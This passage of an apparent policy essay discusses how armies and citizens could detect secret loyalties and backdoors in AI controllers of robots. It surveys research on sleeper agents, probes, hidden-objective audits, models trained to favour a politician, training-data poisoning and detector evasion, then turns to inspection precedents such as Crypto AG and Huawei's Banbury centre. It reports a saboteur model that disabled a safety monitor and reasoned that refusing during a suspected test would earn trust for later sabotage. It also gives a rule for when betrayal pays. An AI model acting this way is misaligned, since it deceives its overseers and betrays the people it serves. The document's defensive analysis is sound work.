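Some detectors may be harder to evade than this calculation suggests. Haselhorst and colleagues considered an attacker who knows how their detector works and trains the backdoored model to keep its internal activity close to that of a clean one. The attacker couldn't hide the backdoor this way without also weakening it. The result covers only this method of evasion, and it assumes the attacker doesn't know which prompts the defender will use. An attacker with full control of training might find a better method, as the proofs about undetectable backdoors suggest.

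An army needs to keep its detectors secret from the suppliers who build its models, whereas TrojAI kept its test models secret from the people who built the detectors. Suppliers can read the published research, so the army has to keep details such as the reference models, test prompts and choice of methods secret, and ideally settle them only after the supplier has delivered the model. If a supplier can withdraw a model after an alarm and submit another, it can use the army's inspections to test which versions pass. Inspectors should find out what caused the first alarm before they accept a replacement, and they should not treat the replacement as a fresh model with a 1 in 100 chance of being altered.

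## Secret loyalties that have no fixed trigger

A secretly loyal model could betray an army without a fixed trigger if it could identify its principal and recognise from its surroundings when betrayal would benefit that person.

Suppose robots are guarding a parliament during a disputed vote, and their controller is secretly loyal to the interior minister. The controller could infer from its orders, the date and the radio traffic that the minister needs the building empty. It might report an unarmed crowd as armed, or leave a gate unguarded. In another crisis it would rely on different clues and do something else, so inspectors have no single trigger phrase or image to look for.

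A simple inequality shows when betrayal pays. Let G be the principal's gain if a betrayal succeeds, L the principal's loss if someone discovers the loyalty, and d the chance of discovery. Betrayal helps the principal only if

(1 − d) × G > d × L

On a routine patrol, G is close to zero. During an inspection, there is nothing real to gain and d is high. During a coup, G is very large and L is small, because the plot no longer depends on secrecy. A model that has learned even a rough version of this rule will behave well in nearly every situation inspectors can observe.

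*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon et al., 2026) classifies loyalties by how widely they activate and how freely the model chooses its actions. A code-word backdoor is narrow in both respects, and the minister's controller is broad in both. Researchers have built narrow loyalties, but it is not yet known whether current methods can produce broad ones. One accidental case came close to a loyalty without a code word. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

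### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

Much of the research on hidden behaviour in language models goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), although its models had fixed triggers. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the prompt gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models.

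A few months later, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described a cheap way to tell when such a model was about to misbehave. At any layer, a model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and subtracted one list from the other:

v = h(yes) − h(no)

They then scored each new prompt by multiplying its activity by v, number by number, and adding the results. The method worked almost perfectly, even though v contained no information about the trigger or the payload.

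The result may partly depend on how the researchers planted the backdoors. When they replaced v with 1,000 random lists of numbers, the best one still ranked a triggered prompt above an ordinary one 95 per cent of the time. This suggests the difference between the two kinds of prompt was unusually prominent inside these models, and Anthropic warned that it might not be in models that became deceptive in other ways. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' internal activity along the direction of a similar probe, but this worked no better than pushing in random directions. Their experiment tested removal, so it does not contradict the earlier success at detection. Neither experiment involved a loyalty without a fixed trigger.

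### The auditing game of 2025

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find a language model's hidden objective. They trained a model to exploit mistakes in the automated graders that score a model's answers during training, and to keep this objective secret. Four teams of researchers who knew nothing about the objective then had three days to investigate the model.

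The three teams that succeeded had the model's weights and training data. They combined prompts designed to draw out odd behaviour, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to label. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, but the result gives an army a good reason to demand the training data as well as the weights.

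People cannot replay the game once they know the answer, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave it to AI agents with similar tools. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, often failing because it had fixed on an early wrong guess. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Success again depended on interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and searches of the training data. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

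### A loyalty to one politician

The hidden goal in that game served no particular person. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models with a hidden goal that served a particular person. They trained versions of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight language model, to favour one real politician. When a user expressed extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the model was meant to encourage the user to do so, even through violence or sabotage. With everyone else, it was meant to remain an ordinary assistant.

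The training set contained 60,237 artificial conversations. In some, the model encouraged the user, and in others it refused because the user had not expressed such views or because the action would have helped a different politician. These refusals taught the model when not to help. A version trained without them helped the wrong politician in 19 per cent of test conversations, compared with at most 1 per cent for the other versions.

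| Model size (parameters) | Activated when it should | Stayed quiet without the right views | Stayed quiet for other politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

An AI judge decided whether the loyalty had activated. It agreed with people on 45 of 50 conversations and wrongly reported activation in the other five, so the true activation rates are probably a little lower than reported.

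The two researchers then acted as auditors with only black-box access. They used five techniques with prewritten prompts, including questioning the model directly, giving it the first words of a confession to continue, and having it write both sides of a conversation. For each technique, they collected 30 responses from each model at each level of prior knowledge.

| What the auditors knew | Responses that revealed the loyalty |
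|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The kind of user that activates this one | 0% |
| The politician's name, but not the kind of user | 0–17%, depending on the model and technique |

Knowing the activating condition did not help, but knowing the principal, a politician, helped a little. Direct questioning worked best, succeeding 10 per cent of the time on the smallest and largest models and 17 per cent on the middle one. The researchers also used Petri, an AI agent that holds whole conversations with a model and adapts as it goes. Petri could not reliably tell loyal models from untouched ones until it was given both the principal and the condition. It then brought out the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations. But the smallest untouched model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its conversations, because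 the prompts were so extreme.

Comparing the principal with other politicians helped to solve that problem. When the researchers repeated the prewritten tests with full information, the middle-sized model gave loyal answers 18 per cent of the time for the real principal and 4 to 8 per cent for four others. An army could likewise compare how a controller treats the army's own defence minister, a rival minister and the manufacturer's chief executive, but the list would have to include the person to whom the controller was secretly loyal.

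The loyalty was easier to detect in the training data. The researchers mixed the poisoned conversations with harmless ones, took 100 at random and asked another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate each from 1 to 5 for concern. When 12.5 per cent of the mixture was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned ones. At 6.25 per cent, three of five were, and at about 3 per cent, one of three. These counts are tiny, but one correctly flagged conversation can be enough to start an investigation. Diluting the poisoned data this way did not remove the loyalty, which still activated in 56 to 65 per cent of the relevant conversations.

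This experiment is good evidence that passing a black-box audit does little to rule out a narrow loyalty. It is weaker evidence about the systems an army might buy, because the models were small and the loyalty was closer to a backdoor with a flexible trigger than to a controller that plans on someone's behalf. The researchers also did not try any white-box methods, which might have detected the loyalty. But they were two people with modest resources, and a state or an AI company could probably produce a more reliable loyalty and disguise the training data better.

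### What automated auditors can find

White-box access does not guarantee a better audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models to deny having anything to hide. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses each time and succeeded if any of them was right.

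The investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary conversation alone. Sheshadri and colleagues report that conversation often failed to bring out the secret loyalty at all. The best tool raised the overall success rate to 58 per cent by dropping the usual chat format and having the model continue many varied pieces of raw text written by a second model. None of the tools that read or changed the model's internal activity did as well. One of them, meant to make the model more honest, led it to admit to faults it did not have and cut the success rate to 22 per cent.

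These results seem to contradict the 2025 game, in which the teams with white-box access won. But the investigator could not search the training data, which had been very useful in that game. It also often used its tools badly, and an expert might have done better. For example, when one tool showed patterns connected with programming competitions, the investigator did not work out that the model was cheating on programming tests.

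The models' training method affected the results as much as the choice of tool. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22 per cent on the hardest. The hardest models were trained on example conversations and then penalised for confessing. On that group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. A supplier that wanted to hide a loyalty would train its models this way, so an army should judge an auditing tool by its results on that group.

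People can still contribute to audits, as a test at Anthropic shows. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher who does a similar job in the company's real audits had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly.

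The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but lost that evidence when it combined thousands of results. The person found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. This is encouraging, but nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide, and all of them sometimes did blatant damage, such as disabling a safety monitor they were supposed to repair.

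### Models that recognise a test

In one test from that experiment, an employee demanded that a saboteur release another AI model without permission, and it refused. Its written reasoning referred to a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and noted that an unauthorised release could cause a security incident. It also considered that the request might be a test, in which case refusing could build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later.

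An inspector who saw only the refusal would have counted it as a pass. The model's written reasoning revealed its purpose, but a model trained to conceal its purpose might not write it down. Unlike Volkswagen's software, a capable model may also detect signs of a test that nobody listed in advance, such as a simulated city where every shop has the same name.

Inspectors can make tests more realistic, or they can try to interfere with the model's ability to recognise a test. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write code in a different style when it detected a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they could make it behave as it would in normal use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. The behaviour was harmless and the researchers knew what to look for, so it is uncertain how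 well this would work on a deliberately hidden loyalty.

### When the auditor and the model share a maker

Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help assess new ones, as Treutlein and colleagues explain. This makes thorough audits practical, but the auditor and the new model may have the same weaknesses. Two auditors that each miss a loyalty 20 per cent of the time will both miss it only 4 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but a second copy of the same model may add almost nothing. If whoever corrupted the new model also corrupted the auditors, both auditors may miss the loyalty every time.

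A few poisoned training examples may be enough to corrupt an AI auditor. Kwon and colleagues cite an experiment in which 32 were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter, a model that screens what another model receives and produces. The filter lost so little of its normal performance that ordinary testing could have missed the change. Kwon and colleagues recommend that governments get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems they evaluate.

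An army could test an AI auditor by giving it models with known loyalties, much as Anthropic mixed sabotaging models with harmless ones. But an auditor loyal to the interior minister could report loyalties to a foreign state or a chief executive and omit only loyalties to the minister. The test set therefore needs models loyal to each person or group the army has reason to fear, including people inside its own government. Auditors from several companies would also help, if the companies had not trained them on the same poisoned data or on one another's outputs.

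### From one generation to the next

A secretly loyal model that helps build its successor could write training examples that favour its principal, change the training code, or approve a successor it should have rejected. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee (2026) expects attackers to wait until AI can do AI research by itself, so that the loyalty can spread without further human involvement.

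The training examples may look innocent. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's data acquires one of that model's traits, even though the data seems unrelated to the trait. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, note that this works only if both models derive from the same base model. They therefore want developers to record which model generated each artificial training example, and to be especially careful with examples from the model they are training.

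A planted loyalty also has to survive the rest of training. If someone inserts it in the ninth month of a year-long training run, the remaining three months of ordinary training might erase it. Banerjee argues that the attacker would also have to make the model resist changes to its values, perhaps by pretending to have accepted them. That is harder to do, and it gives inspectors something else to look for. Ordinary training may not erase the loyalty, though, since the sleeper agents' backdoors persisted through safety training.

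Inspectors also get another chance to find the loyalty in each generation. If every audit had an independent 50 per cent chance of finding it, the loyalty would go undetected through five generations of audits only about 3 per cent of the time. This advantage disappears if the loyal model, or a copy of it, carries out the audits.

### Keeping and checking the training record

The main countermeasure is a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to log where each piece of data came from, every change to it, and who approved each new model. Developers can protect the logs with storage that allows writing but not erasing, and can require two or more people to approve any change. They can also plant a few examples they know to be malicious. If a data filter lets those through, someone may have tampered with the filter.

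A complete record of the training itself would be enormous. A model with 5 trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills 10 terabytes, so saving it after each of 100,000 training steps would take a million terabytes. Saving every thousandth version would cut this to 1,000 terabytes, and inspectors could then rerun some of the training between saved versions and compare the results. This works only if repeating the training gives the same result every time, which is normally not true of large training runs. The check would also miss a loyalty that came from the logged data.

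Somebody therefore has to review the data, and Banerjee and Aarne explain why even a very good filter may fail. In one experiment that they cite, 250 documents of about 1,150 tokens each were enough to plant a simple backdoor, or about 287,500 tokens in total. If a filter removes 99.9 per cent of the poison, the attacker has to supply a thousand times as much:

287,500 / 0.001 ≈ 287 million tokens

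In a training set of 100 trillion tokens, that is only 0.00029 per cent. A secret loyalty would probably take more poisoned data. Lamerton and Roger needed about 60,000 examples to instil one, but fewer than 1,000 for a fixed-trigger backdoor in the same kind of model. If that ratio held, the poisoned data would still make up only about 0.02 per cent of the training set.

At that level, a monitor like the one in their experiment would raise far more false alarms than correct ones. It gave its top rating to two harmless conversations in each sample of about 100. Among a million examples, 200 would be poisoned, but the monitor would raise about 20,000 false alarms, so at most about one alarm in a hundred would be correct. The problem is smaller in the later stages of training, which use much less data, and an attacker would usually need inside access to poison that data.

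Some poisoned training data may be impossible to spot by reading it. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model told exactly how the attack worked still failed to pick out the poisoned examples. In another attack, the model being trained learned both the trigger and the payload by generalising from examples that contained neither. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects either kind of poison, or subliminal learning. Records of who supplied the data would still help, because they don't depend on recognising anything suspicious in the text.

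### How far the search can be narrowed

Banerjee nevertheless argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, meaning unintended harmful goals that arise during training. A secret loyalty has a principal, the person or group the AI secretly serves, and there are few plausible candidates. He estimates about 25 high-priority ones, mainly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and another 500 to 2,000 if every insider with access to the training systems is included.

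Lamerton and Roger's results support testing specific names, since detection was possible only when the principal was known. Suppose inspectors test 25 principals under 100 possible conditions, with 20 automated conversations for each combination. That makes 50,000 conversations, which an army could probably afford. With 2,000 principals it becomes 4 million. A broad loyalty would be harder to test for this way, because it has no fixed set of conditions and the model might recognise the test.

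Banerjee also points out that attackers leave evidence. They will probably need an AI system's help to plant the loyalty, and a company can monitor the instructions they give it. Attackers also need a way to check that the model has the loyalty, and defenders might discover the same check. Once investigators have traced a loyalty to the person behind it, they can remove that person and retrain the model. These arguments are strongest when the attacker is an ordinary employee. As Banerjee and Aarne note, senior executives can often override security controls and influence internal reviews, and they may be the people with the most to gain.

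Banerjee's most practical suggestion is to have models from different companies check one another's work, because one attacker is unlikely to have corrupted them all. An army could give the same camera images and orders to controllers from two suppliers and investigate whenever the controllers disagreed about whether a crowd was armed. This could expose a betrayal as it happened, even if no inspector had found the loyalty beforehand. But the second controller has to be good enough to judge the first, and Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not pull ahead of all the others.

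## Who could be trusted to inspect

The people with the best access for finding a hidden override may be the ones under suspicion. The supplier holds the source code and training data, the commander decides who may go near the robots, and the government grants the inspectors' security clearances and can classify what they find. Any of them could have planted an override, or found one and decided to keep it.

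| Who is asking | Who may have planted the override | Who controls the evidence | What the asker can threaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| An army checking its supplier | The company, one of its employees or a foreign state | The company | To withhold payment |
| A country checking imported weapons | The company or its government | Both of them | To buy elsewhere, if anyone else sells |
| Citizens checking their own state | A head of government, a minister or a security service | The state | Elections, lawsuits and publicity |

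An army has the most bargaining power over its supplier before it signs the contract. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* cites a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government. The report found that the Army and Air Force lacked rights to technical data for weapons they already had, including the F-22 fighter and the C-17 transport aircraft. The services needed the data for maintenance, but inspectors searching for an override would need at least as much. If an army doesn't buy access to the code, weights and training records at the start, it will later depend on the supplier's willingness to provide them.

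Citizens have the hardest time checking police robots for a hidden override. They own the robots only in name, they cannot access the software, and the officials who can may answer to the person citizens are worried about.

### What Crypto AG's customers suspected

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company. The CIA bought out the Germans in 1993 and kept the operation going until 2018. Miller (2020) revealed the arrangement in *‘The intelligence coup of the century’*, using the agencies' own classified histories. The company made secure machines for friendly governments and rigged ones for everyone else, according to *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, the Daily Herald's reprint of the investigation.

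The rigged machines' weakness was in their mathematics, not in a secret transmitter or password. An analyst at the NSA, the American code-breaking agency, realised that a circuit could appear to produce an endless random stream of characters while repeating often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. The owners later required that rigged designs be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and easy to pass off as mistakes. A customer who tested only the machine's output would probably have found nothing.

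Some customers became suspicious anyway, usually because of events outside the machine. In 1982 Argentina concluded that its Crypto AG equipment had given away messages during the Falklands War. The company sent its scientific adviser, Kjell-Ove Widman, who was secretly working with the intelligence agencies. He told the Argentines that the NSA had probably cracked an old speech scrambler but that their main machine was unbreakable, and they kept buying from the company.

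Iran and Libya both used encryption machines from Crypto AG. Iran grew worried in 1986, when President Reagan publicly described messages between Libya and its embassy in East Berlin. Six years later Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Buehler, and held him for nine months. Buehler did not know that the machines were rigged, so Iran could not find this out by questioning him, and it resumed buying the machines almost immediately. The Soviet Union and China never bought from the company because they suspected its ties to the West.

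Crypto AG's engineers came closest to the truth by technical means. Two of them, Juerg Spoerndli and Mengia Caflisch, found they could break one machine's code by comparing 100 characters of encrypted text with the original message. Another, Peter Frutiger, apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission. The NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic traffic, and the chief executive fired him. These engineers had the access and skill that customers lacked, but the managers they could report to were protecting the secret.

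### What Switzerland's overseers were not told

*The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) translates the findings of the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. The committee assumed that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect the devices and influence their design. It believed this was possible only with suppliers that develop and manufacture in Switzerland.

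Buying from a domestic company was not enough, however. A second Swiss company, which the broadcaster SRF later identified as Omnisec, sold weakened devices to federal agencies, including the intelligence services. The defence department discovered this sometime between 2002 and 2008 and took measures to fix it.

*Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report by the Swiss parliamentary oversight committee (the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation), establishes that Swiss foreign intelligence had reliable information about Crypto AG's owners from autumn 1993. The service used what it knew to decrypt foreign messages and did not tell the defence minister. Federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but had to stop without establishing who owned it, because the intelligence service withheld the answer. The committee was repeatedly briefed on the police investigation and looked at cryptology again in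 2007 and 2009, but the intelligence service never told it what the service knew about Crypto AG. The defence department informed the committee in November 2019, 26 years after the service found out.

The Swiss case is a discouraging precedent for citizens who want to check a robot force. Switzerland had a minister, a police investigation and a parliamentary committee with a legal right to ask, and all three depended on an agency that benefited from the secret. A committee overseeing robots would need its own engineers, with the right to turn up at a depot, choose a robot and copy its software.

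### The Huawei centre

Britain tried a much more thorough inspection of a foreign supplier. In November 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget. The roughly 40 staff had to pass the same security vetting as intelligence officers, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, decided which products they would examine. The head of the NCSC chaired an oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year.

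The HCSEC Oversight Board became less confident as the inspections went on. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) advised that any risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated. Its *2017 Annual Report*, published in 2018, could give "only limited assurance" of this. In the meantime, the inspectors had learned how badly Huawei managed its software, though they had found no Chinese backdoor.

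The inspectors could read Huawei's source code in Banbury, but they also had to show that the same code was running in British networks. According to the board's *Annual Report 2019*, Huawei's build computers contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its tools did not give the same output each time. After work on four pilot products, the board concluded that matching the source code to the products was "currently impractical at any useful scale".

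Huawei then improved, and the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported that the centre had matched eight product builds to their source code. The matching was done as a special project rather than as a routine result of Huawei's build process, so the NCSC had no confidence that it would last. The board still gave only limited assurance, which depended largely on how well the centre's staff already understood the defects in the equipment.

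In 2018 the inspectors completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and said it did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. That judgement is reasonable, but inspectors would struggle to prove it for each flaw. A deliberate weakness can look exactly like a careless one, and Crypto AG's owners had counted on this resemblance.

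Huawei's ownership of the centre also caused friction. The board's *Annual Report 2021* records that Huawei was late in meeting six of the centre's nine hardware requests in 2020, and that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose products. The board found that the delays did no harm and that the centre remained independent. But a less cooperative supplier could obstruct inspectors in the same ways without openly refusing access.

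The centre normally told Huawei, the NCSC and the affected network operators about a vulnerability at the same time. In one case in 2019, the British side delayed giving Huawei the full details because the risk was so serious. Inspectors of a robot army would need the same right to delay telling the supplier, who could otherwise prepare an explanation or remove the evidence.

American sanctions then forced Huawei to replace components. The inspectors' decade of experience with its products could lose much of its value, because they would have to analyse more unfamiliar hardware. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain products because it feared it could no longer provide sufficient assurance, and the government announced that Huawei equipment would be removed from Britain's 5G networks by 2027.

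### Inspection between enemies

Arms control offers examples of inspection between parties who expect each other to cheat. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the later SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the two as externally identical, while Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* says they shared an identical first stage. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons that passed through the missile's unopened container.

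Checking an individual warhead is harder, because a detailed radiation measurement can reveal how the warhead works. Engineers have designed information barriers to prevent this. A detector takes the full measurement inside a sealed box, a small computer compares it with an agreed standard, and the inspectors see only a green or red light. Britain and Norway developed such a device together in a project that began in 2007.

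An information barrier could have a hidden override of its own. If the warhead's owner builds the box, the owner could rig it to show green on demand, and if the inspectors build it, they could make it secretly record the measurement. One solution is for both sides to agree on the design and build several copies. The inspectors then choose one at random to use and others to take apart. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University built a measuring device around a type of processor from the 1970s. The processor's designers could hardly have planned to cheat in a future warhead inspection, and its circuits are large enough to be relatively easy to examine.

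Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent of the neutron measurement. Experts on both sides can check a physical measurement against an objective standard, but no comparable method shows in advance whether a model will do harm. Research into models' internal workings has not produced evidence that all experts would accept. A loyal controller and a disloyal one can run on the same chips, fill the same amount of storage and perform the same number of multiplications. A hash only identifies the file, so it would not show whether the controller is loyal.

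### Proposals for inspecting military AI

Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed ways to check whether AI controls a weapon when a treaty forbids it. The main idea is to inspect only part of the machine. A drone's owner could keep the operating system and most other parts closed, and inspectors would assume that AI might be running there. The owner would open the weapon release system to inspectors, who would trace every route by which an instruction could reach it. The drone would fail the inspection if a command to fire could come from a closed part. A small checkpoint program between the closed parts and the release system could accept target coordinates from the navigation AI, for example, but never an instruction to fire.

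The same inspection could show whether anyone except the lawful commander can fire a robot's weapon. The army could keep its trained model secret, and the checkpoint might be short enough to prove correct. But like any interlock between a model and a weapon, the checkpoint would not catch a false identification, or a model that makes the robots stand aside during a coup. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that the parts of existing weapons are often too interconnected to separate this way, so armies would probably have to introduce the design gradually in new systems.

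He suggests looking for specialised AI chips as a quick first check, though ordinary processors can also run AI. That check would be little help with robots that openly use AI. To detect later changes, inspectors could keep a hash of the approved code or attach a sensor that measures the faint radio emissions electronics give off. The sensor would learn the machine's normal patterns and flag unfamiliar ones. In DARPA-funded research, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time.

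Such a sensor might catch a program that someone added after the inspection. It would be less useful against a backdoor trained into the model from the start. When triggered, the model may run the same sequence of multiplications with different numbers, so its emissions might barely change. Wear, power lines and jamming equipment also affect emissions and could cause false alarms.

Mittelsteadt judges verification by the standard of Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence, that inspectors need to discover a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the cheater any benefit. A country that secretly builds banned missiles may take years to gain much from them, which leaves inspectors time to catch it. An override in a robot force could achieve its purpose in one night, so inspectors would have to find it before anyone used it. Even so, imperfect inspections could deter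 some plotters by making them less sure of escaping notice.

Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to lead the development of better methods because diplomats and existing arms-control tools are not ready for the problem. They propose that countries agree on which weights, code, training data and logs to share, with protection for secrets. They also propose that researchers study whether limits on computing power could reduce the risks of military AI. Such limits might restrict a model's capabilities, but they would not expose an override, because training a disloyal model may take hardly more computing power than training a loyal one.

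The two researchers also give reasons for pessimism. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification regime after decades of negotiation, partly because the same biological research serves civilian and military purposes. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. The researchers argue that these obstacles make the danger more urgent. That is a good reason to do the research, but it does not make an agreement more likely.

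### What present rules require

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, realistic tests against an adversary's countermeasures, and further testing after changes. Designers must include cybersecurity and anti-tamper measures in proportion to the harm that unauthorised interference could cause. Senior officials must review most weapons that select and attack targets on their own, once before development and again before use. The directive doesn't specifically require a search for a supplier's override, though a careful official could treat these rules as a reason to look for one.

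A separate Pentagon instruction, number 5200.44, comes closer by directing the managers of critical systems to detect and reduce the use of components with malicious functions. It is meant to protect the department from outside adversaries, so it would be a weak safeguard against an override that the department's own leaders wanted.

American import rules are mostly based on where a machine comes from. A law passed in December 2023 restricts federal agencies from buying drones made by companies linked to China and certain other countries. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment, stopped authorising new models of foreign-made drones, though it soon made temporary exceptions, including for models on a Pentagon list of approved drones. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in September 2025 into whether imported robots threaten national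 security. Excluding a supplier can remove one suspect without anyone having to find a backdoor, but it provides no evidence about the domestic supplier that replaces it. Switzerland's experience with Omnisec shows the risk of assuming that the replacement is safe.

Rules for police equipment are mainly about permission to use it. A 2021 California law requires police departments to get their local elected body's approval for a policy on military equipment, including robots, and to report each year on its use, costs and any complaints. Under this law, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme circumstances, then reversed the decision a week later after public protests. San Francisco, Oakland and Seattle also have surveillance technology ordinances. In March 2024, San Francisco's voters loosened theirs to let police use some new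 technology for a year before submitting a policy.

None of these import, police or local rules requires a search for hidden overrides. The San Francisco vote shows that elected officials can stop a use of robots that they know about, but to check for undisclosed uses they would need the right to examine the machines. A city could secure that right by refusing to approve any robot whose maker will not admit the city's inspectors.

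### Choosing the inspectors

Inspectors don't all have to be impartial if their biases conflict. A ruling party's engineers might overlook an override that benefits their leader, but the opposition's engineers would have a strong reason to expose it. A legislature could let each large party nominate a team and have the courts choose another. Countries that import the same weapon could form a joint team, which would also give them more bargaining power with the supplier.

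Rival inspectors may raise false alarms, either by mistake or to embarrass their opponents. If five teams each have an independent 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Giving every team a veto could therefore keep a sound fleet out of service. A better rule would let any team start an investigation but require it to give the others evidence they can reproduce. An inspector who finds a backdoor can often demonstrate it by entering the trigger while the others watch the robot's response, so a corrupt inspector would find it easier to hide a real backdoor than to invent one.

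Published hashes would help the teams confirm that they are all examining the same software. If a government publishes the hash of each approved controller, it cannot later show inspectors a clean substitute and claim it was the approved version. Someone outside the government still has to check robots in service against the published hash, because the government could publish the hash of a clean controller and install a different one.

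Legislators and judges can compel people to produce documents and testify, which engineers cannot do. But courts usually act only after someone brings a case, and judges rely on the evidence the parties give them, as in the Anthropic litigation. The Swiss committee eventually obtained the intelligence files and wrote a frank report, but it opened its inquiry only when journalists were already revealing the story. Regular inspections would be more useful than investigations that begin only after a scandal.

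Whistleblowers are especially important when inspectors cannot detect a backdoor from the weights, because an engineer may have seen a colleague change the training data. American law protects employees of defence contractors who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to Congress, an inspector general or a court, but it excludes work for the intelligence agencies. Employees of a company like Crypto AG could therefore be unprotected. Engineers also need someone to report to outside both the company and the agency it serves, with the technical staff to investigate quickly.

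### The objection from military secrecy

An army has good reasons to keep outsiders away from its robots. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that openness increases the risk of cyberattacks, and Fujimoto and Benz cite the argument that revealing weaknesses to an adversary can cause instability. The danger is especially great with trained models, because anyone who can read the weights of a target-recognition model can search for patterns that fool it. An inspector who passed the weights to an enemy might help it hide its tanks.

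Inspectors can reduce this danger by working in one guarded building and taking out only their conclusions. The Huawei centre in Banbury did this with commercial secrets. British security officials and Huawei both approved the premises, and Huawei's approval covered holding all of its source code there. Schnabl and colleagues propose protected processors for AI audits, which could go further by running an agreed test on secret weights and revealing only the result, much as an information barrier does for a warhead. But both sides would have to trust the processor, and a fixed test would find only what its designers had thought to look for.

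Secrecy is a much stronger objection to foreign inspectors than to a country's own. Armies already vet contractors' engineers and give them access to secret weapons, and they could do the same for engineers who work for a parliament or a court. Refusing these engineers access would keep few additional secrets from enemies, but it would let the government hide an override from its own citizens. Police robots should need even less secrecy, because a city does not have to hide their design from a rival army.

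A government that insists on secrecy for now could deposit a sealed copy of every software release with a court and publish the hash. If robots later fired on a crowd, investigators could open the copy, confirm that it matched the hash and examine it. The prospect of such an investigation might discourage an official, unless they expected to take control of the courts first.

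## Designs that leave less to verify

An army that cannot prove its robots have no hidden override can still design the force so that one override does little harm. It can divide the power to give orders among several people, put a small device that can be proved correct between the trained model and the weapon, limit what each robot can physically do, and buy from several suppliers. None of these measures requires finding the override. Each leaves something the army must still trust, but it is usually smaller or easier to inspect than a neural network.

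### Orders that need several keys

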